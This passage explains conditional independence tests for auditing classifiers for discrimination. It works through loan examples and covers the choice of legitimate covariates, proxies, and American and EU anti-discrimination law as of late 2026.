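# Conditional independence tests as fairness audits of deployed classifiers

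## What does a conditional independence audit test?

A conditional independence audit is a statistical check for discrimination in decisions that a classifier makes about people. A classifier is a program, usually built by machine learning from records of past cases, that sorts people into categories or scores them. Lenders use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, and employers use them to screen job applicants. The results often differ between groups. For example, a lender's classifier may approve fewer women than men. That difference alone does not establish discrimination, because the groups may also differ in something a lender may properly consider, such as income. So the auditor checks whether approvals still differ between women and men with the same income.

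Every complaint of discrimination rests on a comparison of this kind. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, describe a woman at a consulting firm who claims that the firm treats her differently from the men in her position. By comparing herself with those men, she accepts that the firm may treat other positions differently, for example by paying senior staff more. An auditor must make the same concession explicitly by naming the variables that are allowed to account for a difference.

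### The notation

The protected attribute, A, is the group membership, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not depend. The output, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is the decision, score or rank that the classifier returns for a person. The true outcome, Y, is what the classifier is meant to predict, such as whether a loan applicant would repay. An auditor can observe Ŷ immediately but can observe Y only later, and often never for applicants the lender turned away.

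The auditor compares groups among people who have the same values of the legitimate covariates, L, also called the conditioning set. The remaining inputs, W, are the classifier's inputs that are not in L. If L is income, W might contain an applicant's debts, years in the current job and postcode. Papers in this field don't share a notation. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, write Y for the quantity being compared, X for the covariates and Z for the group, while Ritov and colleagues use x for the output and z for the covariates.

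Most of the trouble comes from W. A classifier that used only income would give any two people with the same income the same result, whatever their group, and would pass an audit that conditions on income. Real classifiers use more inputs because they improve prediction. Removing A from the inputs does not ensure that they pass, since W may carry the same information. Ritov and colleagues describe American car insurers that charged drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods more. The insurers cited a higher risk of accidents there, but consumer advocates suspected them of getting around the law, because postcode predicts race well in a segregated city. A proxy is a variable that carries information about the protected attribute and affects the output without independent justification.

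### A worked example

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, a and b. Its classifier approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 600 | 300 |
| High earners with approval | 480 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Low earners | 400 | 700 |
| Low earners with approval | 120 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| All applicants with approval | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |

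Group b's overall approval rate is 75% of group a's, which fails the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring that people often apply to other decisions. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

But within each income level, the two groups have the same approval rate, so once an applicant's income is known, the group gives no further information about the output. This is called conditional independence and is written Ŷ ⊥ A | L, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given". The whole gap of 15 percentage points comes from income. The approval rate is 50 points higher for high earners, and the share of high earners is 30 points higher in group a, which gives a gap of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. No calculation can settle whether the difference in income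 justifies the gap.

If the classifier instead approved only 20% of group b's low earners, 140 people rather than 210, with everything else unchanged, group b's overall approval rate would drop to 38%. Of the resulting 22-point gap between the groups, 15 points would still come from the difference in incomes and 7 from the lower approval rate for b's low earners (0.1 × 0.7). Conditional independence would fail even though high earners are approved at the same rate in both groups, because it has to hold at every value of L.

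Conditional independence can also fail when the classifier passes the four-fifths test. If the classifier approved 40% of group b's low earners, b's overall approval rate would be 52%, or 0.87 of group a's, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But low earners in group a would then be less likely to be approved than low earners in group b, and a difference in either direction violates conditional independence.

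The four-fifths rule has an uncertain future. It now appears in the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies published on 25 August 1978. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescission would not end the other agencies' use of the guidelines or change the statute that lets workers sue over selection procedures with unequal effects.

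### Two forms of one hypothesis

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, which the tester gives up only if the data fit it badly. In a conditional independence audit the null hypothesis is that no disparity remains once L is fixed. It has two common forms. The first is the one above:

Ŷ ⊥ A | L.

The second compares two distributions directly. For every value l of the legitimate covariates,

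P(Ŷ | A = a, L = l) = P(Ŷ | A = b, L = l).

The hypothesis is that, among people with the same L, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in both groups. A test of the hypothesis in this form is a conditional two-sample test, with group a as one sample and group b as the other.

The two forms amount to the same thing, and the proof is short. Conditional independence means that, at a given l, the probability of an output and a group together is the product of their separate probabilities:

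P(Ŷ = y, A = a | L = l) = P(Ŷ = y | L = l) × P(A = a | L = l).

Dividing both sides by P(A = a | L = l) leaves P(Ŷ = y | A = a, L = l) on the left, the chance of output y for a member of group a with covariates l, and P(Ŷ = y | L = l) on the right, the chance for everyone with those covariates. The same division works for group b, so both groups' chances equal the overall chance at l and therefore each other. Conversely, if both groups have the same chance q of output y at l, the chance for everyone at l is an average of q and q, which is q. Multiplying q by either group's share at l gives back the product formula.

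The division is possible only if both groups have members at l. If group b contained no high earners, the two groups could not be compared among high earners. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the covariates have the same range of possible values in both groups. How well this assumption holds in real data depends on overlap, the extent to which both groups contain people with the same values of L. Their null hypothesis also requires the two distributions to agree only with probability one, so a mismatch at values of L that practically never occur does not count.

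One practical difference between the two forms is whether the auditor fixes the number of people from each group in advance. The usual theory of conditional independence tests assumes that these numbers are left to chance, as when an auditor draws 2,000 applicants at random. An auditor who instead collects 1,000 from each group departs from that assumption. Lee and colleagues show that the auditor can still apply any conditional independence test to two samples of fixed size, and keep its large-sample guarantees, by discarding a small, randomly chosen part of the data.

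Independence is also symmetric, so if A doesn't help predict Ŷ once L is known, Ŷ doesn't help predict A either. In the original example, group a makes up 36% of all low earners (400 of 1,100) and also 36% of approved low earners (120 of 330). After the change to group b's low earners, group a makes up 46% of approved low earners (120 of 260), so knowing that a low earner was approved now helps a little in predicting their group.

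For yes-or-no decisions, equal distributions mean equal approval rates. For scores, the hypothesis is stricter, because equal averages are not enough. If every low earner in group a scores 600, while half of those in group b score 500 and half score 700, the averages are equal, but a cut-off at 650 approves nobody from group a and half of group b. This cannot happen if the full distributions agree at every value of L. Ritov and colleagues, who call the criterion conditional parity, point out that it survives any further processing of the output alone, so a score that satisfies it will still do so after a lender turns it into decisions with a common cut-off. However, equal approval rates at today's cut-off do not guarantee equal score distributions, and moving the cut-off may expose a difference.

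### p-values, false rejections and power

An auditor sees the classifier's outputs for a limited number of people, not its long-run approval rates. Even if the null hypothesis is true, the rates in the sample will differ somewhat by chance. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a difference at least as large as the one in the data. By convention, many testers reject the null hypothesis and report a disparity when the p-value falls below 5%.

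Suppose the auditor's data are the altered figures, in which the classifier approves 120 of 400 low earners in group a and 140 of 700 in group b. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.0002, far below 5%. With a tenth of the data, 12 of 40 against 14 of 70, the rates are still 30% and 20%, but the p-value is about 0.24, so an auditor with the smaller sample would report no disparity.

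A test can go wrong in two ways. It can indicate a disparity when there is none, or miss one that exists. The rate of the first error is called the false rejection rate, or type I error rate. An auditor who rejects conditional independence when the p-value is below 0.05 accepts a false rejection rate of 5%, provided that the p-values are correct. Testing many subgroups separately raises the chance of a false rejection. If no subgroup has a disparity, 20 independent tests at 5% each have a 64% chance of producing at least one false rejection, unless the auditor corrects for the number of tests.

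Power is how often a test reports a disparity of a given size when there is one. If the classifier's true approval rates for low earners are 30% in one group and 20% in the other, samples of 400 and 700 give a power of roughly 96%. Samples of 40 and 70 give roughly 23%, so more than three in four audits of that size would miss the disparity, and a pass provides almost no reassurance.

Large samples create the opposite problem, because even a tiny disparity can produce a tiny p-value. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) simulated an online pricing rule like one that the office retailer Staples had used, which gave discounts to customers living within 20 miles of a competitor's store. Among 494,436 simulated customers, 6.1% of those with incomes under $50,000 got the high price, compared with 5.7% of the rest. The p-value for this difference was about 3 in 10 billion.

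For this reason an auditor needs a measure of the disparity's size as well as the p-value. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) takes the absolute gap between the groups at each value of L and averages it over the population. In the altered loan example the gap is 0 for high earners and 10 points for low earners, who make up 55% of all applicants, so the average is 5.5 points. Ritov and colleagues instead require the largest difference between groups at each value of L to stay within a tolerance; by that measure the lender's disparity is 10 points. The average suits an auditor who wants to know the total amount of unequal treatment, but it can hide a severe disparity in a small stratum, which a limit on the largest gap would catch.

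### Related criteria

Several fairness criteria for classifiers differ only in what they condition on. Demographic parity, Ŷ ⊥ A, conditions on nothing and requires the same distribution of outputs in each group. Conditional demographic parity, Ŷ ⊥ A | L, conditions on the legitimate covariates and is the null hypothesis of the audit. Equalised odds, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, conditions on the true outcome. For a loan, equalised odds means that those who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people with the favourable outcome, here those who would repay. Xu and colleagues note that the conditional criterion becomes demographic parity when the conditioning set is empty and equalised odds when the set is just Y.

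A classifier can satisfy one of these and fail the others. In the original loan example, demographic parity fails because the approval rates are 60% for group a and 45% for group b, but conditional demographic parity holds. Suppose that in both groups 90% of high earners and 50% of low earners would repay, and that within each income level the classifier approves applicants who would repay and those who would not at the same rate. Then, among applicants who would repay, 66% of group a and 52% of group b get a loan. Among those who would not, the figures are 42% and 34%. Equalised odds therefore fails for both kinds of applicant, again because group b has fewer high earners.

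Demographic parity does not guarantee conditional demographic parity either. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* describes a hypothetical lender that approves 50% of men and 50% of women. Within each of three income levels, however, men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher. The overall rates are equal only because 60% of the women have high incomes, compared with 10% of the men.

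The best-known real case shows the opposite pattern. In autumn 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, a ratio just under four-fifths. When Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell took department into account as the variable L, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that admitted few applicants of either sex.

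The right criterion depends on the decision. Ritov and colleagues consider demographic parity suitable for allocating places at public secondary schools, where a lottery among applicants achieves it, but unsuitable for judging the police. They cite an American Civil Liberties Union figure that black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. That ratio alone cannot distinguish unequal enforcement from unequal use. If use differed between the groups, a police force that charged every user and nobody else would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalised odds. Equalised odds compares people with the same true outcome, Y, so it requires accurate records of Y. This limitation matters more for loans, where past repayment data may be biased against a minority.

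Conditional demographic parity is older than the current tests for it. Ghassemi and colleagues trace it to work by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders from 2011 and 2013. In 2015 Tramèr and colleagues built the idea into FairTest, a tool that let developers search their own applications for what they called unwarranted associations. These are statistically significant links between a protected attribute and an output, in some meaningful part of the population, that no explanatory factor accounts for. Developers could name "explanatory attributes", the counterpart of L, and FairTest would measure the association that remained after controlling for them. In 2017 Ritov and colleagues defined conditional demographic parity in general form, both as equality of conditional distributions and as conditional independence, and showed that demographic parity and equalised odds are special cases.

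FairTest also divided users by attributes that did not justify a disparity, such as state or race, to find the subgroups where the disparity was largest. In the simulated Staples prices, the gap between income groups was negligible nationally, but FairTest found a larger one among white customers in California, where 8% of those with lower incomes got the high price, compared with 4% of those with higher incomes.

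## Which covariates count as legitimate, and who decides?

FairTest's users choose the explanatory attributes themselves, and no calculation can show whether they chose well. The hypothetical lender's 15-point gap disappears when the audit conditions on income, so an auditor who includes income has decided that the lender may reject low earners more often, even though one group has more of them.

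A variable can predict the true outcome without being a legitimate covariate. In a society where one group is poorer, race itself (A) may predict repayment, but nobody proposes to condition on it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains why more data would not help. A lender wants to know how reliable an applicant is but sees only a record, such as a credit score. One auditor may assume that the record reflects reliability faithfully, while another may assume that the groups are equally reliable and that any difference in their records is measurement error. The data fit both assumptions because nobody observes reliability directly.

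### What the decision-maker needs

Under the criterion with the most legal support, a covariate is legitimate if the decision-maker needs it. A lender, for example, did not cause the differences in income among its applicants, and it needs to be repaid. Ignoring income would also harm people by lending them money they could not repay.

Until July 2026, federal rules on American lending contained a test of this kind. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abolished the test, describes it. A lender could keep a neutral practice with unequal effects only if the practice met a legitimate business need and no practice with less unequal effects would reasonably serve that need as well. The old commentary gave the example of requiring a minimum income for an overdraft. The requirement might exclude more women than men,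 but the lender could probably keep it if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

Which covariates count as legitimate depends heavily on how strictly a court reads "need". Any variable that slightly improves prediction also slightly improves profit, so a lenient reading allows almost everything, including the postcodes that American car insurers defended as a measure of accident risk. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, partly over a model that used the average default rate at an applicant's college. That rate plausibly predicts default, but using it counts other students' defaults against the applicant, and the attorney general alleged that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

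Conditioning on a variable that passes the test can still make too much of the gap between groups look legitimate. Suppose, as before, that 90% of the hypothetical lender's high earners and 50% of its low earners would repay, a difference of 40 points. The classifier's approval rates for high and low earners differ by 50 points. If approvals followed repayment exactly, the gap between the groups would be 12 points (0.4 × 0.3) rather than 15. An audit that conditions on income treats all 15 points as legitimate, because it compares only people with the same income and cannot detect a classifier that gives income too much weight.

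### What people chose

Luck egalitarians, such as the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen, hold that inequality is unjust when it comes from bad luck, including the luck of birth, and acceptable when it comes from people's own choices. An auditor who agreed would condition on the job someone applied for but not on their parents' wealth. On this view, Berkeley did not wrong women by admitting fewer of them if more of them had chosen departments that rejected most applicants.

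Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who found that pattern, were less comfortable with it. They suggested that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects. A choice that someone makes under pressure, or from few options, is a weaker excuse.

In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer allows for this by measuring a person's effort as their rank within their own group. Suppose the median student in group a studies ten hours a week and the median student in group b studies six, because more of group b have paid jobs. Roemer would count the two as having tried equally hard.

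Conditioning only on a person's rank within their group is a much stricter standard for an audit than it looks. Exactly a tenth of each group is in its own top tenth, and the same goes for every other rank, so ranks have the same distribution in both groups. If the outputs also match at every rank, they must match overall. The standard therefore requires demographic parity as well as matching outputs at each rank. It excuses no overall difference between the groups, even though the auditor's aim was to excuse differences that people chose.

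Whether people chose a trait is also a poor guide to the legitimacy of some covariates that almost everyone accepts. For example, an airline may test pilots' eyesight even though they do not choose it.

### Which causal paths are fair

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Niki Kilbertus and colleagues shifted the focus from variables to the paths by which a protected attribute A affects a decision. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from A to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. They define a proxy as a variable that A also influences, but whose effect on the decision we do not accept.

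Suppose sex affects both income and gaps in employment, and a lender's classifier uses both. If income is the only resolving variable, the path through income is acceptable and the path through employment gaps is not. If the graph has no other links, conditioning on income blocks the first path, so any remaining difference between the sexes must come through employment gaps. If the auditor also conditioned on employment gaps, the audit would not detect the unfair path.

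The method is useful mainly because an auditor must draw the graph and defend each path. It also explains how the same variable can be legitimate in one decision and questionable in another. For example, department is a resolving variable at Berkeley if women chose their departments freely, but not if the university steered them toward certain ones.

The definition still depends on the words "in a way that we accept", and the graph does not show which influences we should accept. Auditors also cannot determine the graph from the data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that even after an auditor has specified the resolving variables, two different graphs can produce identical data, with unresolved discrimination in one and none in the other. An auditor therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs using any statistic computed from those data.

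Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in 2020. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department treats the two as separate, but they argue that expectations about what women study are part of what the social category of sex is. If they are right, an auditor cannot rely on the causal graph and has to argue directly about what fair treatment of women requires.

### What past injustice has shaped

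On a more radical view, few covariates can justify a disparity, because earlier discrimination produced the group differences in them. For decades the American government declined to insure most mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. A lender that conditions on housing wealth accepts that history as a reason to refuse a loan, and the refusal makes it harder for the next generation to build wealth. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustice in this way, even when they had no part in it.

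Taken to its conclusion, this view removes every covariate from the conditioning set, which turns the audit into a test of demographic parity. Such an audit could not distinguish a lender that adds its own discrimination from one whose decisions only reflect income differences between groups, although the two call for different remedies. It would also make whichever firm makes the decision pay to repair an old wrong, and some borrowers would be harmed by taking loans they could not repay.

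These are reasons against treating no covariate as legitimate, but they don't refute Hellman's duty, which Hellman treats as one consideration that others can outweigh. A covariate might then excuse a disparity when the decision depends heavily on it, as a decision about a large mortgage depends on income, but not when the decision-maker could manage nearly as well without it. In practice, this is close to a strict reading of business need.

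### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American courts have had to decide case by case which covariates are legitimate, and the answer depends on the kind of claim. In a disparate treatment case, the claimant must show that someone treated people differently because of a protected attribute. The natural comparison is between people who looked the same to the decision-maker in every other respect, so the conditioning set contains nearly everything else in the file.

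If the legitimate covariates L include every input except the protected attribute A, any classifier that does not receive A will pass. Such an audit can catch a classifier that uses race or sex directly, but not one that relies on a proxy.

In a disparate impact case, which concerns a neutral rule with unequal effects, the decision-maker has to justify each covariate. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Before 1965, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company then opened the other departments to them but required a high-school diploma and, for new employees, two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees who had joined the better departments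 before these requirements were introduced, and who met neither, were still doing their jobs satisfactorily. The company could not show that the diploma or the tests measured ability to do the work, so the Supreme Court held both requirements unlawful, regardless of the company's intent.

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist at Yale, has used the case to show how a control variable can defeat a disparate impact inquiry. Among 1,000 white and 1,000 Black men who match the census figures, the diploma rule makes 340 of the white men and 120 of the Black men eligible. An audit that controls for the diploma finds no disparity, because in both groups every man with a diploma is eligible and no man without one is, so it clears the rule that the Court struck down.

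Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into employment law in 1991. An employer must show that a practice with unequal effects is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a worker can win by identifying a less unequal alternative that the employer refused to adopt. So the employer proposes a covariate to condition on, the worker disputes it, and a court decides. Regulators rarely name the covariates in advance, although Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted a list of permitted controls for life insurers.

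### American law in late 2026

In lending, disparate impact has lost much of its federal support. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in any credit transaction, and since 1977 its regulations had recognised an "effects test" (another name for disparate impact). The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, replaced that language with a statement that the Act does not provide for the test.

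The dispute is mainly about wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. The CFPB found no comparable language about effects in the credit statute and considered the congressional reports behind the old regulation too weak a substitute. Its opponents pointed out that the Senate report among them cites *Griggs* as a guide to applying the credit statute. They also argued that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" covers effects, because the Court had used the same phrase in *Griggs*.

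The CFPB was also concerned, as a matter of policy, that lenders would take race into account to avoid liability. Its critics replied that the bureau had given no example of a lender doing so. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change.

The new rule still forbids lenders from designing or applying a neutral criterion as a proxy intended to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Whether a postcode can excuse a disparity then depends on why the lender uses it, which a file of inputs and outputs does not show. When lenders asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, the CFPB declined to write an answer into the regulation. It also left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone can establish disparate treatment.

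Two lawsuits challenge the rule. In one, BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lending models for discrimination, joined the National Fair Housing Alliance as plaintiffs (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer reports.

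The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit statute, took the same position on 7 August 2026. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the commission commits to dropping disparate impact claims in every context while continuing to bring disparate treatment claims. It objects that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently", which would make nearly every business a potential defendant. A justified practice is lawful despite its effects, but the FTC says the business-necessity defence often gives little protection in practice. If so, the dispute is about how readily courts and agencies accept a covariate, which is a reason to define the conditioning set more clearly and not necessarily to abandon the inquiry.

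Neither the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) nor the Justice Department can undo *Inclusive Communities*, so disparate impact claims over housing and mortgages continue. A 2013 HUD regulation set out what each side must prove in these cases, but on 14 January 2026 HUD proposed repealing its disparate impact rules (HUD, 2026). If HUD completes the repeal, courts will have to decide these claims without its test, according to Lehman's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026). The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from its regulations for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

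Many states are moving in the opposite direction. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published in September 2026 by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, creates no new duties but restates their view that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes and that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful. It also treats justification as dependent on context, so the needs of a particular business or profession may excuse unequal effects in hiring. California's regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, make an employer's own anti-bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing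 that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

One lender may need two conditioning sets for the same model. Federal agencies now check car loans only for intentional discrimination, but a mortgage applicant can still make the lender justify each covariate it offers in its defense.

### Comparison groups in the European Union

Indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart to disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker cannot objectively justify the rule. Before considering the justification, a court has to decide who is in a comparable situation, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, show how much depends on that decision. The EU's directives do not define the comparison group, so the European Court of Justice has had to rule on whether part-time workers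 are comparable with full-time workers, and same-sex civil partners with married couples. Each ruling settles the status of a covariate. If part-time and full-time workers are comparable, an employer cannot condition on working hours from the outset and has to defend their use at the justification stage.

The Court's comparisons can be narrow. In *Maniero*, a man with a law degree from outside the EU argued that a German scholarship disadvantaged people by ethnicity because it was open only to those who had passed the German state law examination. The Court demanded a specific comparison and found no evidence that the condition affected any particular ethnic group more than others. In *Jyske Finans*, which concerned extra identity checks for a car loan, the Court refused to presume a person's ethnicity from their country of birth. Sweden's Labour Court accepted a broader comparison in a case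 about a Swedish-language requirement for a job. It agreed that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found it justified.

Courts have also used a different test, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. A rule fails it only if a protected group makes up more than half of the people the rule disadvantages. The test works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. In their hypothetical company with 100 white and 10 Black employees, a decision that harmed all 10 Black employees would pass if it also harmed at least 10 white employees.

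They recommend conditional demographic disparity (CDD) instead, which measures departures from conditional demographic parity. For each value l of the legitimate covariates, let r(l) be group b's share of the people the classifier rejects and s(l) its share of the people it approves. The disparity at l is r(l) − s(l), which is positive when group b is over-represented among the rejected. Because independence is symmetric, it is zero at every l exactly when approval rates match at every l. To summarise, Wachter and colleagues average the two shares over all values of L, weighting each value by its number of applicants. They report the averages separately, and subtracting one from the other gives a single figure:

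CDD = Σ [n(l) / n] × [r(l) − s(l)],

where n(l) is the number of people with covariates l and n is the total.

In admissions data from six Berkeley departments, women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones, a disparity of 14 points. After conditioning on department, the weighted averages of these shares are 40% and 42%, so the conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is −2 points, a slight advantage for women.

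This kind of average can hide gaps in opposite directions. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each group at each income level.

| | Approved, group a | Approved, group b | b's share of rejected | b's share of approved | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 80 | 60 | 67% | 43% | +24 points |
| Low earners | 20 | 40 | 43% | 67% | −24 points |

Approval rates differ by 20 points at each income level, so conditional independence fails at both. But the gaps run in opposite directions and the two levels carry equal weight, so CDD is zero. The overall gap is also zero, because the lender approves 100 people from each group. The average absolute gap that Xu and colleagues use would be 20 points. An auditor who reports CDD should therefore also publish the row for each income level.

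CDD also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If the high earners were 100 people from group a and 10 from group b, with the same approval rates of 80% and 60%, the disparity would be about 10 points instead of 24. This makes CDD hard to compare between lenders with different mixes of applicants.

Wachter and colleagues offer conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as evidence for judges, not as a verdict. They want judges to see how large a disparity is, as well as whether it is statistically significant. They leave the thresholds and the choice of conditioning factors to the courts, because a company that fixed them in its own software would be making a legal judgement about itself without authority.

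An auditor in the EU also needs lawful access to A. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring and recruitment software. These providers may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to AI systems outside that category. The General Data Protection Regulation does not list sex and age as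 specially protected data, so a lender can audit for them under the ordinary data-protection rules.

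## What happens when the auditor conditions on too much or too little?

Almost any classifier will pass an audit that conditions on every covariate the lender offers. If the auditor conditions on too few, they will find a disparity in almost every classifier, because groups differ in many things that a lender may properly consider. Either mistake can reverse the audit's result even though the classifier's decisions stay the same.

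### Conditioning on every input

Suppose the classifier does not receive the protected attribute. Its output is then a fixed function of its inputs, Ŷ = f(L, W), where f is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Now let the auditor condition on all the inputs, W as well as L. Everyone with L = l and W = w gets the same output, f(l, w), so

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l, W = w) = f(l, w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, L = l, W = w).

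The groups match at every combination of inputs, so Ŷ ⊥ A | (L, W) holds. This is true whether f is a careful credit model or a rule that rejects everyone from the neighbourhoods where group b lives. It also holds if the classifier tosses a coin, which makes f(l, w) a probability, provided the coin is unrelated to group membership.

Tschantz (2022) explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that knowing one fact about a person usually helps to predict a decision because that fact carries information about other inputs, so it doesn't help someone who already knows all the inputs.

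In redlining, the classic real case, American lenders refused mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that an analysis controlling for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders used the neighbourhood rule to discriminate.

The auditor also gets this trivial pass by conditioning on just the inputs that f uses, or on other variables that reveal them. Local house prices, for example, may identify a postcode almost exactly. Such an audit can detect only a classifier that uses A itself, and an auditor can often check that by reading the list of inputs.

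### What a gap shows about the remaining inputs

If the auditor conditions on L alone, group a's approval rate at l is an average of f over the values of W, weighted by how common each value is in group a:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l) = Σ_w f(l, w) × P(W = w | A = a, L = l).

The formula for group b has the same f and different weights. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap at l = Σ_w f(l, w) × [P(W = w | A = a, L = l) − P(W = w | A = b, L = l)].

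If the remaining inputs have the same distribution in both groups at l, every bracket is zero and so is the gap. The gap is also zero if f ignores W at l, because f then factors out of the sum and the brackets add up to zero. So a nonzero gap means the classifier uses some remaining input whose distribution differs between the groups among people with the same L.

In Tschantz's terms, a variable has "capacity" if it carries information about the protected attribute, and there is "proxy use" if the variable helps to produce the output. An audit can detect the two together, but it cannot tell whether the variable also has an independent justification, because the formula contains neither the true outcome nor the lender's reasons. Capacity alone proves little because it can be measured in so many ways that, in Tschantz's view, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many features only weakly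 associated with the protected attribute.

A gap of zero is not conclusive either, because differences can cancel. A classifier might favour one input that is more common in group a and another that is more common in group b. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) uses conditional independence tests to find features that developers can add to a dataset without making it less fair. This method has to assume that such cancellations do not occur, which is known as faithfulness. An auditor who infers from a zero gap that the remaining inputs are harmless needs the same assumption.

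### The same table with different explanations

For example, an income band might contain 200 applicants, 100 from group a and 100 from group b. The classifier approves exactly those who live in postcode P, where 70% of group a and 30% of group b live.

| | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in postcode P | 70 | 30 | |
| Approved in postcode P | 70 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 0 points |
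| Applicants elsewhere | 30 | 70 | |
| Approved elsewhere | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 points |
| All approved | 70 (70%) | 30 (30%) | 40 points |

The gap is 40 points given income, and zero given income and postcode. The auditor needs facts outside the table to decide which figure to believe. If 90% of applicants in P would repay and only 50% of those elsewhere would, an auditor who conditions on income alone ignores a difference that matters to a lender. But suppose 70% would repay wherever they live. Postcode is then useless for predicting repayment, and an auditor who conditions on it excuses a disparity that has no business reason.

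The table is the same in both cases, and a larger sample would only estimate it more precisely. To tell the cases apart, the auditor needs data on the true outcome, Y.

A more awkward case arises when postcode predicts repayment only because it predicts group membership. Suppose 90% of group a and 60% of group b would repay, regardless of postcode, and that as a result 81% of applicants in P would repay, compared with 69% of those elsewhere. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe a test for proxies that builds on work by Pope and Sydnor from 2011. The analyst fits one regression without the protected attribute and another with it, then checks how much the coefficient on the suspect variable changes. In a regression of repayment on postcode, adding group membership would reduce the postcode coefficient from 12 points to zero.

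But this lender approves nobody outside P, so it will never have repayment data for those applicants.

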